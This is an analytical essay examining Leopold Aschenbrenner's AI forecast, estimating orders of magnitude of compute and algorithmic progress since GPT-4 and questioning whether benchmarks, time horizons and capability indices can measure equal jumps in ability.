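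Anthropic then disclosed that most of its models took much less compute to train than outsiders had thought. On December 4, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A Chinese-language report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. A forum thread about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that the figure includes post-training.

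Mythos and its sibling Fable are the obvious candidates for exceptions to that "most." Vladimir Nesov, the forum poster who earlier estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, replied in the thread with lower numbers. Nesov now considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for Fable 5.0, which is 1.2 OOMs above GPT-4.

The count below uses Grok 4 for the low case, GPT-6 Astra for the middle case and Nesov's original estimate for the high case. For efficiency, it uses 0.2, 0.43 and 0.8 OOMs a year. It leaves out Whitfill's correction, which is too low to fit the direct comparisons between models, and Ho's best guess, which includes post-training.

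| OOMs since GPT-4 | Low | Middle | High | Aschenbrenner's headline rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.85 |
| Total | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Effective compute has therefore grown by roughly 3.3 OOMs, or about 2,000-fold, with a plausible range of 2 to 5 OOMs. This is slightly below the 3.7 OOMs that the headline rates imply and the 3.9 needed to be on pace for 5 by the end of 2027, but both differences are well within the error.

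Compute alone has grown slightly more slowly than the forecast's headline rate and clearly more slowly than its best guess. To be on track for 3 OOMs by the end of 2027, it would have had to grow by about 2.3 OOMs by now. Reaching 3 OOMs would still take a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's, within 13 months.

That looks out of reach. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10²⁷. The supply of chips isn't growing fast enough either. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown 2.5-fold (0.40 OOMs) a year. If the compute used by the largest run grows at that rate from GPT-6 Astra, it will end 2027 about 2.1 OOMs above GPT-4. Adding Aschenbrenner's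 2 OOMs of efficiency gives about 4 OOMs, the total his headline rates implied.

If one counts the Claude models in McCandlish's statement instead of the largest run, the increase in compute over GPT-4 is less than 0.7 OOMs. To be on schedule with so little compute, Anthropic would have needed efficiency gains of at least 0.8 OOMs a year, close to the 0.77 that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from the Llama models. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', so this rate may not hold for the whole industry.

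### Whether efficiency sped up in 2026

The efficiency row assumes that older rates continue, but there are signs that they changed in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

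This fall in loss would invalidate the count if each OOM still reduced loss by the same amount, because growth in effective compute would then have risen from about 0.9 OOMs a year to about 6. More compute cannot explain that, and a sudden sixfold or greater rise in the pace of algorithmic discovery is hard to believe. Part of the fall may come from training data that resembles OpenAI's code more closely. OpenAI also favoured smaller pretraining runs in 2025, so some of the acceleration may be a delayed return to larger ones. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, and points out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning.

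Other guesses about recent efficiency are less dramatic. Nesov thinks the pretraining methods introduced in 2026 are worth about a factor of 3, or 0.5 OOMs, which is one year's progress at Aschenbrenner's rate. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. If the 1.7 OOMs of compute account for at most the rest, total growth since GPT-4 is at least 4.3 OOMs at 60% and 8.5 at 80%. Those totals presumably include post-training, so they overstate growth in Aschenbrenner's sense. Together with the loss data and McCandlish's account, they still make the upper half of the 2-to-5 range more likely than the lower half.

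## Improvements that are hard to express as compute

The count of roughly 2 to 5 OOMs since GPT-4 leaves out a third source of progress, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. These are changes that release abilities a model already has. In *Situational Awareness* he compares early language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Models did much better once users prompted them to write out their steps, a technique called chain of thought. He also counts training on human feedback, tools such as web browsers, longer context, and scaffolding as unhobbling. Scaffolding is software that splits a task into several calls to a model so that the model can plan, attempt and check its work.

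Aschenbrenner leaves these gains out of his sum, so his totals for both jumps cover only base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. He thinks unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale but calls its gains "at least on a roughly similar magnitude". If he is right, the sum omits gains about as large as one of its two terms, and possibly as large as both.

In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave GPT-4 a set of tasks that required it to act on its own. The base model completed 5% of them, the version that OpenAI released completed 20%, and a version with later post-training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%. All three had the same pretraining, so this progress adds zero OOMs to his count.

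### Turning an improvement into compute

Researchers can still express such a gain in compute, using the same kind of comparison as for algorithmic efficiency. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain:

**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

C is the training compute of the model that received the improvement, and C′ is the training compute an unimproved model would need to match it. Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for a small model that beat a larger one because of some technique, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute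 to train, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could call a translation system.

The table gives some of the other results. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5 and many had gains above 20, which roughly matches the range of 5 to 30 that Aschenbrenner cites.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
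|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on short coding problems | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science tests, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
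| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on raters' preferences, over 130 on some other tests, none on many | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Several of these figures are probably too high. The estimate for chain of thought compares two sizes of Google's PaLM, and Google had trained the larger one on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder for the smaller one to match. When Davidson and colleagues used results from newer models, they found smaller gains. The figures may also be too high because the people who invent a technique choose which tests to publish.

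InstructGPT has the largest gain and is the source of Aschenbrenner's claim about human raters. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to steer it towards answers that people rated highly. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so training the larger model had taken about 130 times as much compute.

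The figure of 3,900 is the product of a 30-fold gain from the examples and a 130-fold gain from the reinforcement learning. It implies that the small model matched a plain GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody had trained. The raters were also measuring exactly what the reinforcement learning had optimised.

Even the figure of 130 reflects how little pretraining helps with this task. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. A larger base model continues text better but is not much more likely to answer. When extra compute barely raises a score, any technique that does raise it will look equivalent to a very large amount of compute.

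### Reasoning models

Three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems at length before answering, much as Aschenbrenner had suggested might be possible. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that the gain from this kind of training is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 10, with a range of 1 to 100.

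Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of test score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They read off the compute that matched o1's score and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. This gave a ratio of about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. They got similar results by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the later model was the earlier one plus reasoning training. GPT-4o's compute was itself estimated from test scores, so the result is more a distance along a fitted curve than a comparison with a known training run.

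About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Gains were largest in maths, where software can check the answer, which gives a clear training signal. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that software can check, so it is hard to tell how far the gains extend to ordinary work.

The reasoning models also produced far more text. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this longer thinking and half to the training.

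### Exchanging thinking for training

Aschenbrenner expected longer thinking to be the biggest unhobbling. He assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently were equivalent to a few minutes of work. Millions of tokens would equal several months of work, an increase of 4 OOMs.

To convert this into training compute, he borrowed an exchange rate from the board game Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play it using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Each model examines possible future moves before choosing one, and Jones varied how many it examined. On a 9×9 board, a model with ten times less training compute played equally well if it had about 15 times more compute for this search. Fifteen times is 1.2 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's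 conversion is:

4 ÷ 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs

He rounds this to 3 and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He says this step holds only if language models behave like Hex players, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Jones tested searches of between 1 and 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so an increase of 4 OOMs is well outside the data. Within that range, each model's strength followed an S-shaped curve, with extra search eventually adding little. A Hex program also has the exact rules and can determine who wins at the end of a line of play, whereas a model planning a research project has no such check on its reasoning.

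The Claude figures allow a rough test on a language model. If the total gain was about tenfold and longer thinking supplied half of it on a logarithmic scale, the longer thinking was worth 3.2 times more training, or 0.5 OOMs. It used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs. The table compares this rate with the Hex rate and with a rule of thumb from the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), that 1,000 times more thinking is worth 100 times more training.

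| Source of the exchange rate | OOMs of thinking per OOM of training | Value of 4 OOMs of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 1.5 | 2.7 OOMs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

The last row relies on one model and a total gain that could be anywhere from 1 to 100, so it can't replace the Hex figure, but it suggests that 3 OOMs was optimistic. All three rows also assume that a model can use 10,000 times more thinking, which GPT-4 could not. It lost track or got stuck after a while, and developers had to train later models to keep going.

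### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning takes compute too, and Ord argues that it is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on a maths competition. In one graph, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

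Other OpenAI results fit the pattern. Across o1 and its successor o3, increasing reinforcement learning by 4 OOMs raised the score on a similar test from about 26% to 88%. The last of those OOMs, from o1 to o3, let o3 match o1 with about a third of the tokens.

Ord then estimates what it would take to match one step in the GPT series, which he treats as 100 times more pretraining. By his rule of thumb, it would take 1,000 times more thinking, or 3 OOMs. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as thinking does, so the same step would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

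The early gains took little compute only because developers started from almost nothing, as with the savings behind GPT-5. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thinks that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close to it. Increasing compute by another factor of a million would then mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

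Ord's figure of a million is less certain than the slopes it is based on. He cites Jones and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson for his rule of thumb, but by Jones's ratio, 100 times more training is worth only 15 × 15 = 225 times more thinking. Doubling the orders of magnitude again gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

A commenter in the online discussion *How well does RL scale?* (2025) gave a still lower estimate, guessing that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many OOMs as pretraining, where Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. Matching 100 times more pretraining would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, since a long answer may earn only a single right-or-wrong signal. The commenter pointed out that a constant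 inefficiency would shift the whole curve without flattening it. A better explanation is that answers lengthen as training proceeds, so each attempt takes more compute than the last. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation, and calculated that if length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more attempts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects mainly to the data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 graphs, and Ord read his slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one set of much smaller experiments, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, so later models have probably used it more efficiently.

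More careful measurements exist for smaller models. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)**

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A model trained with that method cannot score above A, however much compute a developer adds. Most runs stop long before the ceiling, and in that range a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both formulas predict maths results reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, but predict coding and planning results less well.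 Doubling compute adds only 0.3 OOMs, so neither formula can support a forecast several OOMs ahead.

### Why the gains do not add up to one number

Aschenbrenner gives a gain of over 100x for human feedback (2 OOMs), over 10x for chain of thought (1 OOM), and 5x to 30x for the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues (0.7 to 1.5 OOMs). Including these gains would add about 4 OOMs to the base count, which is close to the whole base count for GPT-2 to GPT-4.

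But the survey's range already includes chain of thought and training on human feedback, so the sum counts both twice. The gains also come from different tests, so a factor of 100 in raters' preferences and a factor of 10 in arithmetic can't be multiplied into an overall factor of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues suspect that even on a single test, combined techniques are worth much less than the product of their separate gains, although they had too little data to check.

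The gains from unhobbling also depend on pretraining. Chain of thought helps large models more than small ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, among puzzle-solving models of the same size, those with more pretraining were still ahead after fine-tuning on worked solutions, so they had a better start for reinforcement learning. An OOM of base compute may therefore increase the gains from later unhobbling, and simply adding up OOMs would miss this effect.

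Some improvements have no finite compute equivalent. An agent that runs code, reads the result and tries again can do things that a bare model can't do at any size, because the bare model only produces text. Davidson and colleagues decline to give a figure in such cases. A very large equivalent can be just as uninformative. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to support a pretraining run many OOMs larger than Grok 4's, so the run used for comparison may be "a purely fictional hypothetical".

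The conversions also leave out who pays. A developer pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. In the online discussion, Ord gave the example of subscribers who pay about $1 a day. If a GPT-sized improvement took 1,000 times more thinking, the same use would cost them $1,000 a day. Other commenters replied that customers will pay far more for a model that can finish longer and more valuable tasks, and that it only has to be cheaper than a person.

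As the price studies found, though, the cost of a given capability falls quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs fell 10-fold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate, a 1,000-fold extra cost would take three years to disappear. That is a long delay for a forecast that covers less than five years, but the delay affects how widely people use a capability more than when it first exists, because a lab that wants an automated researcher can pay the early price.

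### What this does to the unit

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 compares a base model with a finished chatbot, so the leap in ability that impressed people came partly from post-training. How many OOMs post-training is worth depends on the task. If turning a text predictor into a chatbot was worth 2 OOMs on some task, the jump was 6.5 to 8 OOMs on that task, and Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs of base compute would need another 1.5 to 3 from new unhobbling to match it. Reasoning models supply about 1 OOM on maths and science tests. On a task where chatbot training made no difference, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was only 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and 5 would be enough.

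Besides growth in base compute, Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on a second round of unhobbling, which he expects to turn chatbots into agents that work like remote colleagues. He gives yearly rates for compute and efficiency but not for unhobbling, and he acknowledges that such improvements are probably finite. Some of them, such as picking the most common of many answers, can hardly be improved on once someone has thought of them. This part of the forecast is a prediction that developers will fix particular shortcomings, and a trend line in OOMs can't support it.

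It has done well as a prediction. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that models could not use a computer and mostly did not think before answering. Reasoning training fixed much of the lack of thinking within months. To improve computer use, developers now buy copies of popular websites for agents to practise on, often at about $20,000 each, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Long-term memory has been slower to arrive. One commenter on Ord's analysis calculated that three years of experience at 40,000 tokens a day would take up 44 million tokens of context, when models at the time could handle about 1 million.

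Unhobbling can also improve models when base compute doesn't grow. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have had a newer base model, so pretraining may have contributed some of the gains. Even so, a forecaster who counted only OOMs of base compute would have expected OpenAI's models to improve very little over that period, whereas Epoch AI's overall capabilities index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared.

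## How large the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump was in capability

Forecasters can roughly count the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but the improvement in capability is harder to measure. Aschenbrenner conveys it mainly by comparing the models to schoolchildren of different ages.

### What the three models could do

*Situational Awareness* compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler.

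GPT-2 could sometimes write a few coherent sentences in a row. Its best-known sample was a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, which people had chosen from many worse attempts. It had trouble counting to five, and when a user prompted it for a list of ten favourite animals, the list included "Cockatiel with scales". Its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences taken from the article at random.

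GPT-3 stayed coherent over several paragraphs much more often than GPT-2. It could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and use a made-up word in a new sentence. It was also the first of the three models to be used commercially, mostly to write simple marketing copy.

GPT-4 could write fairly complicated programs and debug them over several rounds, and it solved some high-school competition maths problems. Aschenbrenner used it daily to help write code and revise drafts.

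### Exams and benchmarks

Aschenbrenner supports the top of this ladder with exam results. GPT-4 did better than the vast majority of high-school students on the SAT, a US college admission test, and on Advanced Placement exams, which cover first-year college material. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam for lawyers, where GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10%. After GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029, and GPT-4 got an A two months later.

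He also points to benchmarks on which models reached high scores much sooner than expected. MMLU, released in 2020, was meant to stay difficult for models, but by 2024 the best ones scored about 90%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models scored about 5% in 2021, 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. The mid-2022 score was far above the top of the range professional forecasters had given a year earlier. For comparison, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like maths scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

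The MATH results reflect the whole field's progress more than GPT-4's. According to Aschenbrenner's footnotes, GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release and 52.9% in early 2023, so its scores were close to the PhD student's and far from the medallist's. Google's Minerva had already reached 50.3% by generating 64 answers to each problem and taking the most common one.

The exams and benchmarks also provide little information about GPT-2. Caplan's midterm and the bar exam compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which came out less than a year before it. On a test hard enough for GPT-4, GPT-2 would do no better than guessing, which earns about 25% when each question has four options. A model slightly too weak for the test would get about the same score as one that was far too weak. On a test easy enough for GPT-2, GPT-4 would get nearly everything right. The results therefore show that GPT-4 was much better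 than GPT-2, but they don't measure the size of the gap.

### Why a ranking cannot supply a unit

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the gaps between them. The finishing order of a race is ordinal, because it doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Finishing times are on an interval scale, so a spectator can use them to tell whether the second runner was as far behind the first as the third was behind the second. Temperature in degrees Celsius is also on an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30.

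Nobody seriously disputes that GPT-3 is more capable than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3. But a forecaster who calls a future improvement "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump" needs an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal gains in capability.

Test scores do not measure capability on a uniform scale. A rise from 5% to 50% on MATH may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 95%, because the mix of easy and hard problems determines how fast the score climbs. Exam percentiles are also uneven because most people score near the middle. A few extra correct answers there can move a model past a large share of test-takers, while the same number near the top moves it past very few.

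Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is advancing at about three times the pace of child development. At that pace, four years of AI progress would cover 12 years of growing up, and another four would take an 18-year-old to 30, old enough to have a PhD. This arithmetic works only if people gain the same amount of ability in every year of life. Between 4 and 16, children learn to read, calculate and reason about unfamiliar problems, whereas between 18 and 30 a future researcher mostly gains specialised knowledge and practice in one field, and most people never become researchers.

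A single age also cannot describe a model whose abilities differ so much from a child's. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, observes that a typical high schooler cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Models of the time could write the list but sometimes invented cases. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, yet its accuracy at arithmetic never exceeded 10% on numbers with five or more digits. An average of such uneven abilities depends entirely on which tasks one includes. Preschoolers differ from GPT-2 even more, since they can find their way around a room, handle objects and learn new games from a few minutes of play.

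The essay's main chart adds to the problem by marking school levels alongside a logarithmic axis of effective compute. Critics object that this treats a scale of compute as a scale of human intelligence. Equal distances on the axis are equal numbers of OOMs, so the step from preschooler to high schooler looks as large as the step from high schooler to expert. Drawing the chart this way assumes that equal OOMs bring equal gains, which is what the forecast has to establish. Kannegieter adds that putting human and model growth on the same axis hides differences that may persist however large the models get.

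Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" but still finds the analogy informative. He also acknowledges that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributes most of its failures to hobbling and says the raw intelligence was mostly there. This makes the high-schooler label very hard to test, because any failure can be attributed to hobbling. Kannegieter finds it strange that Aschenbrenner admits the comparison is flawed and then relies on it. The criticism is fair because Aschenbrenner uses the school ages as more than an illustration. He asks readers to imagine covering the same intelligence gap again, and from this he projects AI at the level of PhDs and experts, which his OOM counts do not establish.

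### Measuring the jump in working time

METR's time horizon replaces school ages with the time that people need for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There were 66 very short tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 research problems of eight hours each. These are some examples:

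| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

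Skilled people attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, researchers estimated the time. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

**Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)**

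Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed at two-thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon and at one-third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, puts GPT-4's at about 4 minutes. That is an increase of about 120-fold, or seven doublings. The models were released 49 months apart, so the time horizon doubled every seven months, the same pace that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

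Another 120-fold increase would take the horizon from 4 minutes to 8 hours. A model with that horizon would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working day. On the school ladder, another jump of the same size would produce a model that outperforms PhDs. The prediction therefore depends on the scale used to measure the jump.

The calculation also assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on tasks left out of the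 fit better than METR's straight line did.

GPT-4's 4-minute horizon falls inside the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability can add many minutes. A slightly better model might have had a 15-minute horizon, which would have made the jump from GPT-2 look 450-fold instead of 120-fold.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and these estimates lined up almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's published time horizons. The published figures may therefore work better as a scale of ability than as literal lengths of time. If so, counting doublings is a reasonable way to measure the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, even though the corrected horizon of a model like GPT-4 could be quite different from the published one.

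### The weak end at GPT-2

GPT-2's figure also has problems. METR wrote the very short tasks because it could not otherwise measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. In these, a model chooses a file, decides which team should handle an alert, completes a word of code or does a simple sum. The longer tasks require it to work through a problem on a computer. Few tasks fall between the two sets, and models' success rates drop abruptly from the short tasks to the longer ones.

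METR also timed the short and long tasks differently. Its own staff did the very short tasks in a web app whose clock started only after they had read the general instructions. Outside contractors did most of the longer ones, and their times include understanding the task. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings, they found that people often spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of GPT-4's 4 minutes is probably this kind of overhead, which GPT-2's 2 seconds mostly excludes, so the real jump may be smaller than 120-fold.

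The two figures also come from different versions of the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the remaining models were no longer available, and others, including GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the original estimates for models going back to 2019. For GPT-3, METR tested a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original.

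### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities, including maths, science and common-sense reasoning. It overcomes the limits of individual tests by linking them through the models that took them. Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test place both models on the same scale, and their other results then show how much easier or harder the other two tests are. With enough overlap, a statistical fit can compare models that have no tests in common.

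Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects scores to capability:

**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark results, not compute or release dates. The table shows the expected scores on WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

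| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who looked only at ARC-AGI would see more than twice as much progress as one who looked only at WeirdML.

The zero point and the size of an ECI point are arbitrary, which is as harmless as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

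However, those steps are equal because of the S-shaped formula. Under that formula, raising a benchmark score from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much added capability as raising it from 50% to 60%. If scores instead rose in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the two gains would take the same amount. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose benchmark study developed the method behind the index, tried both shapes and found that they fitted the data about equally well, with the straight line explaining 87% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86%. Benchmark results therefore cannot establish which gaps in capability are equal, and the ECI is an interval scale only if the S-curve is assumed.

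The index also starts too late to measure the whole jump. A commenter on the launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, pointed out that the index omits models from before 2023 and suggested extending it backwards with older benchmarks that current models have mastered. Ho, Denain and colleagues had earlier data for only a handful of models. On their scale, which uses different units from the ECI, a version of GPT-3 scores 1.01 and GPT-4 scores 1.62, a gap of 0.61.

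On the same scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 0.99, even though many people found GPT-5 the less impressive step. Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have seemed less of an advance because many notable models were released in between. If so, people's impressions are a poor guide to the size of the GPT-4 jump. Alternatively, they suggest, sparse data may have put GPT-3 in the wrong place. In that case, the scale is unreliable for the models that the forecast uses as its unit.

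Their study gives no value for GPT-2, but it does include a formula for converting capability into time horizons:

**Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

For GPT-4's capability of 1.62, the formula gives 4 minutes, which agrees with the reanalysis of METR's data. Applied in reverse to GPT-2's 2 seconds, it gives a capability of about 0.3. The full jump would then be 1.3 units, with slightly less than half of it between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This estimate uses a formula based mostly on models from 2023 onwards to extrapolate back to 2019. It also derives GPT-2's capability entirely from METR's 2 seconds, so it is not an independent check on METR's estimate of the jump.

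## What scaling laws imply about each further order of magnitude

School ages and time horizons cannot establish that two gains in capability are equal, so the case for equal gains per OOM has to rest on regularities in how models improve. Scaling laws are the best measured of these regularities, and Aschenbrenner relies on them in *Situational Awareness* when he writes that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each OOM of effective compute. Scaling laws make loss predictable, but they also imply that each OOM lowers loss by less than the one before. Loss also predicts useful ability much less reliably than compute predicts loss.

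### How much loss one OOM removes

For a developer that balances model size and data well, the law is:

**Loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is a small positive number. Only the second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying C by ten multiplies this term by 10^(−α), however large or small it already is:

A × (10C)^(−α) = 10^(−α) × A × C^(−α)

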